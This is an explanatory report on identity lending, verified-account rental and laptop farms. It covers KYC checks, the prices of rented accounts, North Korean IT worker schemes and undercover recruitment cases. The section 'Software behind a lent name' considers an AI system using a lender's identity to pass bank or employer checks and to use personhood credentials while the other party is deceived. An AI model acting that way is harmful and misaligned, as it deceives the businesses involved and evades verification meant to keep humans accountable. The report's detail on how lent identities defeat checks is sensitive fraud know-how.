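# Identity Lending, Verified-Account Rental and Laptop Farms

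## What it means to lend a verified identity

Identity lending is the practice of letting someone else act under one's own verified identity, for pay or as a favour. A courier might let a cousin without a work permit deliver under her name, or a student might give a stranger the login to a payment account that he opened with his own passport. The lender usually provides a verified account, meaning one opened after a check tied it to a phone number, a document, a face or a bank account. In account rental, someone pays to use such an account temporarily while it stays in its owner's name, and the price depends on the type of account. A sale transfers the login permanently, but it also counts as lending because the account stays in the seller's name.

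The lender is the person whose identity, account or face is being used, and the renter is whoever uses it. A facilitator is anyone who helps the renter pass as the lender, for example by attending an interview or forwarding pay. A broker supplies identities or accounts to many renters. Some facilitators run a laptop farm, a home or office where employers' computers stay switched on so that workers can control them remotely, as Christina Chapman did in her house in Arizona. The best-documented renters are North Korean IT workers, whose government directs them to earn money for it by taking remote technical jobs under other identities.

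### What a verification check establishes

Banks, exchanges and many job platforms check who a customer is before they open an account, usually called a know-your-customer (KYC) check. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out how such a check should run. The institute's guidelines apply to federal agencies and are voluntary for everyone else.

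Their procedure has three steps. First, the service collects a document and some personal details to single out one real person. Second, it confirms that the document is genuine and that the details match trustworthy records. Third, it confirms that the document belongs to the applicant, for instance by comparing a live image of their face with its photo. If these checks succeed, the service opens an account and attaches "authenticators", such as a password, a phone or a security key, that will unlock it. Later logins check only the authenticators, so anyone who has the required ones can get in.

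Temoshok and colleagues do give the service some duties after enrolment. It must validate a later change of name, tell the account holder about updates, and suspend or close an account that an intruder has compromised. It also sends a notice to a confirmed address once the identity check is complete, which gives a victim of identity theft a chance to object. These safeguards rely on the account holder wanting to keep other people out, but a lender has already agreed to let someone else use the account.

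Their list of threats to enrolment includes bots, forged licences, stolen passports and deepfake video, but not a willing lender. The nearest entry is social engineering, in which an attacker tricks a real applicant into handing over documents or completing the check, perhaps by posing as an employer. Stricter checks may not help. At the highest of the three assurance levels, a trained agent supervises the applicant on site, collects a biometric sample and watches for signs of manipulation or coercion. That would stop many forgers, but a willing lender has a genuine document and the matching face, and doesn't have to lie until after the check, when they hand over the login.

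### The layers, and when each one counts

Most platforms combine several checks. Each platform sets its own schedule, so the timings below are tendencies and not rules.

| Layer | What it ties the account to | When the check usually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Phone number | A line on which the applicant can receive a code | At opening, and again when a login requires a code |
| Identity document | A named person in official records | At opening, and again if the name or another core detail changes |
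| Selfie with liveness check | The face on the document | At opening; some services ask for a new one later |
| Bank account | An account that a bank opened after its own check | When the user adds or changes it |
| Account history | Past work, reviews and contacts under the same name | At no fixed moment; it builds up with use |
| Device and location | The machine and internet connection in use | At each session, or continuously |

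A liveness check tests whether a live person, rather than a photograph or recording, is in front of the camera when the selfie is taken. The phone number and the bank account are partly second-hand evidence, because a platform that accepts them relies on an earlier check by a telecom company or a bank. One cooperative person can therefore satisfy several layers of verification at once.

Account history is harder to produce on demand, which makes an old account worth borrowing. *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*, an FBI public warning of 13 October 2026, describes North Korean workers who pay to use other people's social media and professional networking accounts, many of which have years of legitimate activity.

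The lender's papers do not help with device and location checks, which can flag a login from the wrong country. On 31 July 2026, the United States and ten allies issued a joint warning, *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), as CP24 (2026) reported. The governments told platforms to look for signs including several accounts on one internet address, one account on several addresses within a short time, unusually long sessions, and an account holder whose name does not match the name on the payment account. Platforms can look for all of these long after the first check. Recurring checks create a demand for somebody's spare room and internet connection, in addition to the demand for lent identities that enrolment checks create.

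Employers face a similar gap, because one person sometimes passes the interview and a different one does the job. For this reason, the FBI advised companies in July 2025 to capture images of applicants for comparison with later meetings. By October 2026 it was urging "continuous identity verification throughout employment", saying that no single indicator identifies these workers reliably. This suggests that most employers were not rechecking identity after hiring.

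### Stolen, invented, lent and hosted

A stolen identity belongs to a real person who has not agreed to its use. For example, *The DPRK’s Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes workers at one North Korean company in the Chinese border city of Dandong who put their own portraits on images of Chinese identity cards they had found online, then looked up the cards' real owners to imitate their careers. The report is by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea (the DPRK).

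Temoshok and colleagues define synthetic identity fraud as the use of an invented identity that corresponds to no real person. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team uses "synthetic" more loosely, for personas that mix fabricated details with stolen ones. The looser usage obscures the fact that a real woman is still a victim when her photograph is attached to a made-up name.

A lent identity belongs to a real person who has agreed to its use. *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* reports that Do Phi Khanh, an associate of a sanctioned North Korean procurement agent, "likely allows" the agent to use his identity to open bank accounts. The joint alert describes a more routine version, in which people in third countries supply images of their identity documents and North Koreans use them to register accounts, then do the work themselves.

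People may agree to lend their identity because they have been deceived about who will use it. According to the FBI, North Korean workers advertise simple freelance gigs and present themselves as East Asians who need a temporary US presence, or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. The useful distinction is whether the person knows that someone else will act under their name. Anyone who knows this is a lender, even if they have been misled about who that other person is, while someone who sends in a passport scan for what looks like an ordinary job application, and never learns that another person is using it, is a victim of theft by deception. A lent identity is harder for the platform to spot than a stolen one because every document is real and no victim is likely to complain.

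A host can lend premises or equipment without lending their identity, since the name on the payroll can be anyone's. The host provides a delivery address, a power socket and a domestic internet connection. According to the FBI, US-based helpers receive company laptops, set up remote connections to them, and in some cases ship them to workers overseas.

A single scheme may draw on more than one of these. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang willingly managed laptop farms for workers who used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. The workers obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies, and the scheme brought in over $5 million. Greig's *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that two Americans hosted laptops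 from 2019 to 2026 and also helped workers obtain and use fake identification to get hired or verify bank accounts. The number of laptop farms is therefore a poor guide to how many people have lent their identities.

### The North Korean scheme

North Korea sends teams of programmers abroad, mostly to China, and runs others from home, despite UN resolutions that require member states to send North Korean workers back. Each team has a manager who sets earnings quotas and makes sure the workers have identity documents and payment accounts. The workers find freelance contracts or salaried remote jobs under identities they have stolen, invented or borrowed. Facilitators host the employers' laptops, appear on camera when necessary and pass on the wages, most of which go to the state and help fund its weapons programmes. The FBI found that some workers now subcontract whole jobs to freelancers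 in South Asia or West Africa, so the person at the keyboard may be two steps removed from the person the employer checked. The trade was still busy in September 2026, when US authorities targeted more than 40 homes in Texas in one week and seized 187 laptops and other devices, according to Greig.

The figure most often cited for the scheme is the U.S. Treasury's "nearly $800 million in 2024". The law firm Baker McKenzie, which dates the statement to 12 March 2026, reads it as the amount North Korean IT worker schemes generated in 2024. Treasury published no method or breakdown with it, so the figure cannot be divided between American and other employers, or between income earned behind lent identities and income earned behind stolen or invented ones. Cryptocurrency theft is a separate source of money, which the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team put at no less than $1.19 billion for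 2024.

The same team estimated worldwide IT worker earnings in 2024 at around $350–800 million, so Treasury's figure is at the top of that range. The team counted between 1,000 and 2,000 workers abroad in early 2025 and another 450 to 1,200 in North Korea, with average earnings of about $10,000 a month. That gives a rough total of $174 million to $384 million a year, which suggests the lower part of the range is more likely. The true total may well be higher, because the team calls its headcount conservative and subcontracting lets one worker hold more jobs, but $800 million is better treated as an upper estimate.

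### Software behind a lent name

Software has no legal identity and cannot hold a passport. Temoshok and colleagues state that "subject" and "person" in their guidelines mean only natural persons, which excludes organisations and things. An AI system that needed a bank account or a salaried job could not honestly pass an identity check in its own name. A lender would get it that access by passing the check as himself and then letting the software take over, since later logins test only the authenticator.

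People in these schemes already use AI as a tool. The governments behind the joint alert warned that North Korean workers use it to disguise themselves, and the FBI noted that American helpers buy access to AI models on their behalf. Temoshok and colleagues likewise treat AI as a way for attackers to carry out or scale up familiar threats, and include no separate controls for it. In all of these cases the renter is still human, and how easily software could take the renter's place is an open question.

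Identity lending also matters for proof-of-personhood systems, which are meant to show that an account belongs to one real, unique person. Some designs would issue a personhood credential, a digital token that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who. A lender is a real, unique person, so they could obtain the token honestly and then let software use it.

Many AI agents act in people's accounts without deceiving anyone. A woman who tells an assistant to book her flights, on a site that permits it, is not lending her identity in the sense meant here, because she chose the task and answers for the result, and the site knows or can find out that software is acting for her. When an AI system uses a lender's identity, the lender does not direct the work and may not know what it is, while the bank or employer believes it is dealing with him. Both cases involve software operating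 a person's account and may leave similar technical traces, so a platform cannot tell them apart by detecting automation. They differ in whose instructions the software follows and whether the other party knows about it. A freelancer who uses AI to write code without telling his client may be breaking his contract, but the client is still dealing with the person whose identity it checked. He becomes a lender if he hands the account to a stranger who runs the AI instead.

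## Which accounts are rented and what they cost

People pay for someone else's account when they cannot open one themselves or cannot open as many as they want. Prices range from a few cents for a text-message code to several hundred dollars for a driver account or a video channel.

Whether an account is sold outright or rented by the week depends largely on how often the platform requires something from the original owner. The buyer of a YouTube channel seldom needs the seller again, because the login is enough to run the channel and even rename it. A food-delivery platform pays into a bank account in the owner's name and occasionally asks for a new selfie. Someone who bought a delivery account outright would still need the owner's help to get paid, so it makes sense to pay weekly and stop when the help stops. However, some sellers do offer driver accounts for a single payment, and marketers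 have rented Facebook accounts by the month.

### Phone-verified accounts

Most social platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, assuming that each new user has a phone. A person who wants five hundred accounts needs five hundred numbers, which vendors supply from large banks of SIM cards. The buyer can use each number long enough to receive the code, then finish registering under any name. The price of a number is a useful baseline because it is the cost of passing the weakest check without borrowing anyone's identity.

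*Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced an index that tracks the daily price of such codes for more than 500 platforms and 197 countries. The researchers identified seventeen vendors and kept the ten with the most web traffic. They calculate the index from four of those ten at a time. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a code cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia over the year to July 2025, compared with $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high Japanese and Australian prices to the cost of SIM cards and to photo-identification rules.

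Verification codes for X and Instagram averaged $0.10 worldwide. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so a vendor who has covered the card's cost with codes for the most popular apps can sell the rest for almost nothing. Codes for WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89) cost more. Accounts on both are tied to a visible phone number, so anyone who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. In the thirty days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram.

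The team also bought some codes to test them. Attempts to verify US Facebook accounts succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference came from the type of number, because many platforms now reject the cheap virtual numbers that businesses buy in bulk. Unless the first vendor refunds failures, each working account costs nearly five times the listed price.

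Regulation can affect supply, at least locally. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of third parties, and by September 2025 vendors had stopped offering Russian numbers, although they still sold numbers from other countries.

An older trade did involve lenders. DFRLab's *Internet marketers exploit Facebook ads to rent Facebook accounts in Ukraine* (2020) describes marketers who rented ordinary Ukrainians' personal accounts to run advertisements. One channel offered between $7.10 and $17.80 a month, and a related page paid existing lenders a dollar for each new person they brought in. Even the lowest rent is many times the price of a code. The marketers presumably wanted a real person's established account because Facebook would have less reason to distrust it than a new account that immediately started buying advertisements.

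### Accounts with an audience

Building a following on social media can take years, and a large market sells accounts that already have one. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) used a crawler to collect the asking prices and descriptions from 38,253 listings on eleven public marketplaces between February and June 2024. For the 11,457 listings that linked to the account itself, they also retrieved the account's profile and posts. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for X, $298 for Instagram, $755 for TikTok and $759 for YouTube.

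The study's best-known figure, a total value of more than $64 million, is much less informative. The 345 listings priced above $20,000, fewer than 1% of all listings, account for $38 million of it. The platform totals also fall short of $64 million. TikTok's is the largest at $12.8 million and Facebook's the smallest at about $0.1 million, so the five together cannot exceed roughly $51 million. The study gives the overall median as $157 in its abstract and $120 in its conclusion. The medians for single platforms are safer to use because a few very expensive listings barely affect them.

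*Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) followed 4,641 YouTube channels listed for sale on one large marketplace between October 2024 and March 2025, checking each about every three days. YouTube gives every channel a permanent identifier, so the researchers could recognise a channel even after its name, description and content had changed. Of these channels, 1,024 took on an entirely new identity, and the median time from listing to a new handle was 28.5 days. One channel that had 1.19 million subscribers for its entertaining facts became a political news channel with no trace of its past.

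The repurposed channels gained subscribers on average, so most subscribers apparently did not notice or did not mind the change. Of these channels, 53% later posted material on topics that YouTube's policies regulate, mainly politics, news, religion and making money. The researchers also checked a sample of about 1.4 million channels from outside the marketplace. They used a language model to label changes, and people verified a tenth of the handle changes it had judged. They estimated that about 0.25% of channels had been repurposed within three months.

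These buyers want the audience and discard the identity, whereas a North Korean programmer or an unlicensed driver needs the identity to stay exactly as it was when the platform checked it. Channel sales are therefore only marginally a form of identity lending, but they provide the best evidence of how far asking prices can differ from sale prices. The marketplace disclosed the amounts of 1,590 completed sales, which averaged $731, whereas Cuevas and colleagues give the average asking price as $5,400. They suspect that smaller, cheaper channels are overrepresented among the disclosed sales, which would explain some of the gap. The $5,400 average presumably leaves out the most expensive listings, because the combined asking price of the 4,641 channels was $160.4 million, or about $34,600 each.

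### Networking and freelance profiles

A new professional-networking profile is nearly as easy to open as any other social account, and the Cambridge index lists a LinkedIn verification code at $0.11. North Korean workers pay to use old profiles, which also show a career that a recruiter can look through. The lender's name has to stay on the account because the career must match the name on the job application.

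Accounts on freelance platforms also come with an identity check, a payment account and a record of reviews. Someone may want to rent one because they live in a country the platform doesn't serve, are under sanctions, lost an earlier account to a ban, or have no reviews yet. The lender often has to repeat a check or pass on the pay, which favours renting over selling. Some renters offer a share of the earnings instead of a fixed rent.

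Measured prices are missing for both LinkedIn and freelance accounts. Beluri and colleagues covered five social platforms, but not LinkedIn or any freelance site, and the marketplace that Cuevas and colleagues studied deals in social accounts and websites. The $0.11 is the price of a code for an empty profile. None of these figures is a proxy for the rent of a well-reviewed freelance account in Kenya or Pakistan, whose owner would give up a working income and risk a reputation that took years to build.

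### Delivery and ride-hailing accounts

Among ordinary workers, researchers and reporters have most closely observed the rental of delivery and ride-hailing accounts. Before activating an account, a platform may check the applicant's driving licence, right to work and criminal record. Someone who would fail one of these checks can rent an account that has already passed them. The renter logs in and does the work, the platform pays the owner, and the owner keeps the rent and passes on the rest.

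The Conversation's *I'm always delivering food while hungry* describes research in one English city in 2021 and 2022. The researchers got to know seven undocumented couriers who rented accounts, and interviewed 25 documented account holders, three of whom rented theirs out for periods of a few hours to several weeks. Advertisements on social media typically asked for £55 to £100 a week. One lender, whom the researchers call Sam, charged £70, which is better evidence than any advertised price because he was actually collecting it. The sample is small and, as the researchers say, not representative.

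The renters kept between £900 and £1,500 a month after paying for the account and equipment, and they commonly worked 80 to 115 hours a week. At best that comes to about £4.30 an hour, when the minimum wage for most adults was £9.50. They could also lose the account without warning. A courier called Mario kept looking for replacements in case his account expired or the broker rented it to someone who would pay more, and others rented from several people at once for the same reason. Sam spent much of his time setting up new accounts. Some were in the names of friends and relatives who registered on several platforms so that he could rent the accounts out, which made him a broker as well as a lender in the terms used here.

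The main source for American prices is *For Sale on Facebook*, an investigation published in April 2025 by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group. It found 80 Facebook groups devoted to driver accounts, with more than 800,000 members in total, counting people once for each group they joined. An advertisement from March 2024 listed a DoorDash account for sale at $430, an Uber Eats account at $385 and an Uber driver account at $350, or any of the three for rent at $115 per 30 days. Another, from August 2024, offered Uber accounts for $85 a week or $185 a month and Lyft accounts for $55 a week, with a promise that "each account is registered in the name of a real person".

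In the first of these advertisements, buying an account cost only as much as renting it for three or four months. A customer who was confident of keeping the account for a year would buy it rather than rent. The seller may have expected the platform to close these accounts within months, or expected customers to fear that it would, but one advertisement is not enough evidence to tell.

Other American figures are vaguer. Money's *How DoorDash and Uber Eats Are Fighting Back Against Couriers* cites media reports of rents between $300 and $500 a month, well above the advertised rents. In about May 2026, the *Weekly Roundup* of The Rideshare Guy, a news site for drivers, summarised a CBS News investigation. In it, one of the site's contributors said he could buy accounts in stolen names for a few hundred dollars. CBS reporters in Los Angeles also ordered eight deliveries, and two of the couriers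 did not match the photograph in the app, though eight orders are too few to show how common this is.

A TransUnion survey suggests that renting out gig-work accounts is very common. Business Insider's *Nearly half of gig workers sell or share accounts* reports that 25% of the 1,012 people surveyed said they had rented out an account and 20% said they had sold one. The sample included people who had recently quit gig work or were about to start. TransUnion is a credit bureau that also sells identity checks, which gives it an interest in a high number, so the result needs support from a source without that interest.

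#### The Massachusetts case

Some accounts for rent are in the names of people who never agreed to lend their identities. In May 2021 federal prosecutors in Boston charged nineteen Brazilian nationals over a scheme that used more than 2,000 stolen identities to open driver accounts, which the group then rented or sold, according to the US Department of Justice's *Nineteen Brazilian Nationals Charged in Nationwide Conspiracy to Open Fraudulent Driver Accounts*. The scheme ran from about January 2019 to April 2021.

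The US Department of Justice's *Revere, Massachusetts Man Sentenced in Nationwide Rideshare and Delivery Account Fraud Scheme* describes how Thiago Prado obtained stolen Massachusetts driving licences and bought Social Security numbers on the dark web. He and his partners used them to pass the criminal-record, sex-offender and driving-record checks. Prado then drove on the accounts himself or rented them to people who could not pass the checks, often because they had no Social Security number. Payments went into bank accounts he had opened in the victims' names. In December 2023, a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison and fined him $50,000. Another defendant, Caio Dos Santos, received 32 months. The leader of a similar scheme prosecuted in San Diego received 34 months (US Department of Justice, 2022).

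Priscila Barbosa, who pleaded guilty in the Massachusetts case, collected rent on the accounts and sorted out problems with them, Advocate News reported. She received about $791,000 from renters and platforms combined. Her own estimate was nearly $1.4 million over two years, according to Quartz's retelling of a Wired article. Calculating a rent per account from either sum would require knowing how many accounts she had, and the first sum also includes money she obtained from the platforms through referral bonuses and faked locations.

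A broker with a stock of stolen identities keeps the whole rent and can replace a banned account, while a lender has only their own identity to rent out. Renters may not be able to tell a stolen account from a lent one, and advertised prices cover both. The Tech Transparency Project found one post offering accounts "created with real data and without history", which it took as a sign of stolen information.

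#### Action in Britain

In Britain, account rental grew out of self-employed delivery riders' legal right to send a substitute, provided that they check the substitute's right to work. Some riders used this right to rent their accounts to people nobody had checked. Reuters' *UK tells Uber Eats, Deliveroo and Just Eat to tighten rider account* (2023) reports that the interior ministry told the three main platforms to end the practice in November 2023. By May 2024 the platforms had agreed to stricter checks on substitutes, according to Fortune (2024).

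The Home Office reported that the platforms brought in voluntary right-to-work checks for account holders and registered substitutes, and that by the end of June 2025 they had acted against thousands of accounts. The Home Office's *New operational partnership with delivery giants to combat illegal working* describes a further agreement in July, under which the government gives the platforms the locations of hotels that house asylum seekers, most of whom are not allowed to work. The platforms suspend riders they catch sharing accounts with people who have no right to work.

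Parliament has since extended the penalties for illegal working far beyond traditional employment, through section 48 of the Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Act 2025, according to Lewis Silkin's *Preventing illegal working and right to work checks* (2026). The law firm includes arrangements that allow substitution among those of concern. A revised code of practice took effect on 1 October 2026. A business that carries out the prescribed checks correctly can be protected from a civil penalty if illegal working later comes to light, Business Quarter's *Right to Work rules change for employers* (2026) notes. That gives platforms a stronger reason to check substitutes themselves. By 30 November parcel companies were facing closer scrutiny of their subcontractors over the Christmas season, Business Quarter's *Delivery firms face expanded employment compliance scrutiny* (2026) reported.

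Critics argue that the platforms created the problem. Sigona and Piemontese, in *Crackdown on ‘illegal work’*, call the use of other people's accounts "structurally embedded" in the self-employment model. They describe riders in Birmingham who now avoid their old gathering points and one another, and they obtained figures showing 349 immigration raids in the area in the new government's first nine months, up from 195 in the previous nine. A critic quoted in The Grocer said platforms allow substitutes, even though anyone with the right to work could sign up, because substitution helps the platforms defeat claims that riders are employees.

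The rents from the English interviews date from 2021 and 2022, before all of these measures, so they don't show how stricter checks affected rents. The checks could have raised rents by making usable accounts scarcer, or lowered them by making accounts less likely to last.

### Exchange accounts

A cryptocurrency exchange account that has passed a full KYC check lets the buyer receive, convert and withdraw money under a name that does not arouse suspicion. People under sanctions cannot open such an account honestly, and money launderers prefer not to open one in their own names. Borrowed bank accounts serve much the same purpose.

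There is almost no evidence on price. The Cambridge index includes cryptocurrency exchanges, but it again tracks the price of a phone code, which does not satisfy a document check. The nearest parallel is from 2022, when the Tech Transparency Project found sellers of Facebook business accounts also offering packages of identity cards, passports and Social Security cards for use in verification.

Selling an exchange account outright makes less sense than selling a YouTube channel. The original owner still has the identity document and face used to open the account, so he may be able to persuade the exchange to return it and any money in it. Buyers therefore have reason to value a lender's continued cooperation more than a login alone. They may pay for that cooperation over time, in which case a single advertised price would leave out much of the cost.

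### What sets a price

The published prices come from different years and different methods, and only a few of them record money that someone paid.

| Account | Terms | Price | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone code for a new account | Single use | Average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.26 in the US, $4.93 in Japan | July 2024–July 2025 | Vendors' listed prices, University of Cambridge |
| Personal Facebook account, Ukraine | Rental | $7.10–$17.80 a month | 2020 | Offers to lenders, DFRLab |
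| Facebook or X account | Sale | Median of $14 or $17 | February–June 2024 | Asking prices, Beluri and colleagues |
| Instagram, TikTok or YouTube account | Sale | Median of $298, $755 or $759 | February–June 2024 | Asking prices, Beluri and colleagues |
| Social accounts on one marketplace | Sale | Average of $731 | October 2024–March 2025 | 1,590 disclosed sales, Cuevas and colleagues |
| US driver or courier account | Sale | $350–$430 | March 2024 | One advertisement, Tech Transparency Project |
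| US driver or courier account | Rental | $115 per 30 days; $55–$85 a week | March and August 2024 | Two advertisements, Tech Transparency Project |
| US courier account | Rental | $300–$500 a month | Undated | Media reports, Money |
| UK courier account | Rental | £55–£100 a week advertised; £70 charged | 2021–2022 | Advertisements and one lender, The Conversation |

The widest price differences reflect how hard the verification check is to pass. Receiving a text message costs cents, while an account that has passed a background check costs hundreds of dollars. This does not explain why a TikTok account costs more than a driver account, since anyone can open a TikTok account. The buyer of a TikTok account is paying for its history, and followers are only part of that. Among listings that displayed a follower count, Facebook accounts had a median of 76,050 followers, nearly three times the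 median for Instagram. Yet the median Facebook listing cost about a twentieth as much as the median Instagram listing, though many of the cheap Facebook listings may have been empty accounts that showed no count. Cuevas and colleagues found that the price per thousand subscribers varied widely with a channel's subject. Neither study isolated the effect of an account's age, so a premium for older accounts is plausible but unmeasured.

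Country matters because phone numbers and identity documents are national. A verification code costs about sixty times as much in Japan as in Russia, and a delivery account is useful only where the renter can ride. The renter's potential earnings also limit the price. Sam's £70 a week is about £300 a month, which could be almost a quarter of the takings for a courier left with £900.

Asking prices barely reflect the risk of a ban. When Beluri and colleagues checked the accounts they could see, 48% of those on TikTok were gone, compared with 5% on YouTube, but the median asking prices on the two platforms were almost the same. Owners may have deleted some of the missing accounts, so 48% is not a ban rate, but a buyer paying the median price would still have taken a much larger risk on TikTok.

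An asking price is weak evidence that the seller even has an account. The Tech Transparency Project did not contact sellers, so it could not examine what they were offering. Users of drivers' forums warn that one common offer in the same groups, to "reactivate" a banned account, is a way of stealing money or personal details. Some would-be renters asked to meet the seller face to face, perhaps for that reason. Beluri and colleagues found 185 listings for YouTube accounts with verified status, none of which linked to the channel. On the dark web they found only 65 posts offering accounts, several of which were nearly identical but appeared under different sellers' names, so a count of offers can also overstate how many accounts are for sale.

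## What lenders are asked to do and how they are paid

A lender who rents out a courier account can hand over the login and do little else until the platform requires a new selfie. A salaried programming job takes more work, because somebody has to do the interview, pass the background check, receive the company laptop and appear at meetings. North Korean recruiters often offer a share of the salary for this instead of a fixed rent. They negotiate in private, so much of what outsiders know about the bargaining comes from researchers who pretended to accept an offer.

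### A recruitment that began on GitHub

In *Smile, You’re on Camera*, security researchers Mauro Eldritch and Heiner García describe how they recorded a recruitment from the recruit's side in 2025. García, of NorthScan, a project that tracks North Korean IT workers, played an American developer who was willing to help. Eldritch, of the threat-intelligence company BCA LTD, prepared the "laptops" that the recruiter would use. These were isolated virtual machines from ANY.RUN, a company that sells them for studying malware.

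The recruiters started by spamming dozens of developers with the same message from several accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The sender claimed to run a US job-hunting business and to be struggling with about four interviews a day. They wanted someone to attend these "using my name and resume", and promised help with the answers. After a job offer, the developer could do the work or only attend the daily meetings while a team of five programmers did the rest. The developer could expect around $3,000 a month, plus a reward for introducing anyone else.

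Under those terms, the developer would lend only their face and voice, because the application would use the sender's name and career. By the second call, the recruiter also wanted the developer to lend their name.

García had not received the message. He reasoned that people who wrote to so many developers would keep poor records of them, so he copied one recipient's profile and booked a meeting under that name. At first he kept his camera off, and the recruiter, who called himself Aaron, asked whether he was Black. On a second call of about 20 minutes, García pretended to be naive and let Aaron explain the arrangement.

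Aaron asked for an identity document, full name, address and visa status so that he could apply for jobs as García's character. He wanted a Social Security number for background checks and said a clean criminal record was "very critical". García would have to show his documents to pass KYC checks on various platforms. Aaron also wanted to use the laptop remotely, around the clock.

Aaron offered García 20% of the salary if García attended the interviews himself, or 10% if García supplied only his identity and laptop while Aaron did the interviews. They settled on 20%, and Aaron would also get access to García's email, LinkedIn profile and bank accounts. The difference implies that Aaron valued the interviews as much as the name, documents and laptop together.

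Both rates are low compared with the other approaches that Eldritch and García describe. Usually, a recruiter claims to have about ten developers, and an engineer who attends the interviews, the daily meetings and an occasional call keeps 35%. The $3,000 in the GitHub message fits that share better, since it implies a salary of about $103,000 a year at 35%, compared with $180,000 at 20%. Aaron may have lowered the rate once he had an interested recruit, or his team may have paid less than others.

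When Aaron first got into one of the Windows 10 machines, he looked it over and left a note saying he would not start work until he had all of García's documents and information. The researchers gave him incomplete logins and kept crashing the machines, which delayed him for weeks and stopped him from harming anyone.

The recordings are good evidence of what this recruiter wanted and the order in which he asked for it. They can't show whether he would have paid, because he never got a job under the assumed name. García was also an unusually easy recruit. He asked questions to get Aaron to reveal more, while a real developer might have haggled or walked away when asked for bank logins. The attribution to North Korea is the researchers' own, and the technical evidence they published, such as Aaron's choice of VPN service, is suggestive but not conclusive.

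### An offer through Fiverr

Aidan Raney, founder of the security firm Farnsworth Intelligence, got one stage further. According to Gerut's (2025) Fortune article, *Fake LinkedIn profiles, Webex, and Fiverr*, he learned that North Korean engineers were running a profile on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, and wrote to ask how he could get involved. Within days he was on calls with three or four people who all called themselves Ben and did not seem to realise that he could tell them apart.

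The Bens would write Raney a new LinkedIn profile, send out the applications and do the programming. He would appear at video meetings and daily check-ins, and pass on 70% of his salary through cryptocurrency or a payment service. They wanted his real identity because it would survive a background check, but they gave him an invented career in mapping software and altered his headshot to look different from other photographs of him online. During a job interview, they typed answers onto his screen. A private company that works for the US government then offered him a full-time remote job at $80,000 a year, which he turned down.

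Raney's 30% would have been $24,000 a year, or $2,000 a month. An employer would normally report the whole $80,000 as his income, so he would have had to pay the tax on the Bens' share as well as his own, unless they took theirs after tax.

Gerut's account relies mainly on what Raney told her, while García's calls are on video. But Raney's experience involved a real employer, and it shows that at least one was ready to hire based on a coached interview. Both men work in security and could pass for developers, so neither case is much evidence about recruits without technical skills.

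### What the recruiters' own files contain

Recruiters look for freelance accounts as well as salaried jobs. *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters*, a report by Heiner for the Security Alliance, examines scripts, slides, chat logs and identity documents recovered from the online storage of suspected North Korean workers. Heiner is apparently the same person as Heiner García, so the report is not fully independent of the undercover operation, but it uses different evidence.

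Under the standard arrangement in the scripts, the recruit opens an account on a freelance platform, or hands over an existing one, and lets the worker operate it from the recruit's computer. Clients pay the recruit, who keeps 20% and forwards the rest, usually in cryptocurrency. If the platform requires a photo of the applicant holding an identity document beside their face, the recruit takes it, often under the recruiter's direction.

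In one exchange from September 2024, a Ukrainian woman registered an account for a worker to use and only then asked how the two of them would make money from it. The platform blocked the account soon afterwards because the worker had used it so heavily, for at least 19 hours.

### Tasks that need a body, an address or a login

By October 2026 the FBI had seen recruiters pay Americans for a much longer list of services. They appeared on camera, took part in interviews and meetings, verified fraudulent identities, and gave access to their social media or professional networking profiles. They also shipped packages and kept work devices online at home, and some provided urine samples or fingerprints. The bureau warned that these actions are illegal. It said dozens of North Korean teams were hiring facilitators, partly because employers had become better at spotting the North Korean workers.

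Some of these tasks must be done in person, such as taking a drug test or giving fingerprints for an employer. Interviews and meetings require someone to be seen and heard, though the worker can sometimes do this. The person who turns up need not be the one named on the application. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* describes a North Korean team that altered the photographs on driving licences to match whoever would attend the interview or drug test. Nisos, an investigations company, learned this by staying in contact for months with a worker who had applied for a job at the company and did not know he was a source.

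The same investigation suggests that recruiters want help with interviews because so few lead to offers. The team's 22 operatives sent more than 170,000 applications between December 2024 and September 2025, and 13% led to an interview. Those roughly 22,000 interviews led to 76 job offers, or about one for every 290 interviews. Nisos gives the success rate as 0.35% of applications, but this must be the rate per interview, because 76 offers from 170,000 applications is only about 0.04%.

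A host needs an address to receive a laptop, keep it connected and post it elsewhere, preferably in the country where the employer thinks the worker lives. The host's own name does not have to appear anywhere. Rubrik's *The Facilitators* (2026), a companion piece to a podcast by the journalist Nicole Perlroth, describes a 21-year-old in Cincinnati called Lexi who hosts a work laptop. The laptop's login screen shows the name of a man with an invented career.

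To lend an established profile, a freelance account or a bank account, the lender only has to share a login at first. The lender can live anywhere and may have nothing more to do for months. But the platform may ask for a new selfie without notice, and only the lender can provide it. The FBI's list includes verifying a fraudulent identity, which could require the lender to appear on camera or only to provide a code from a phone.

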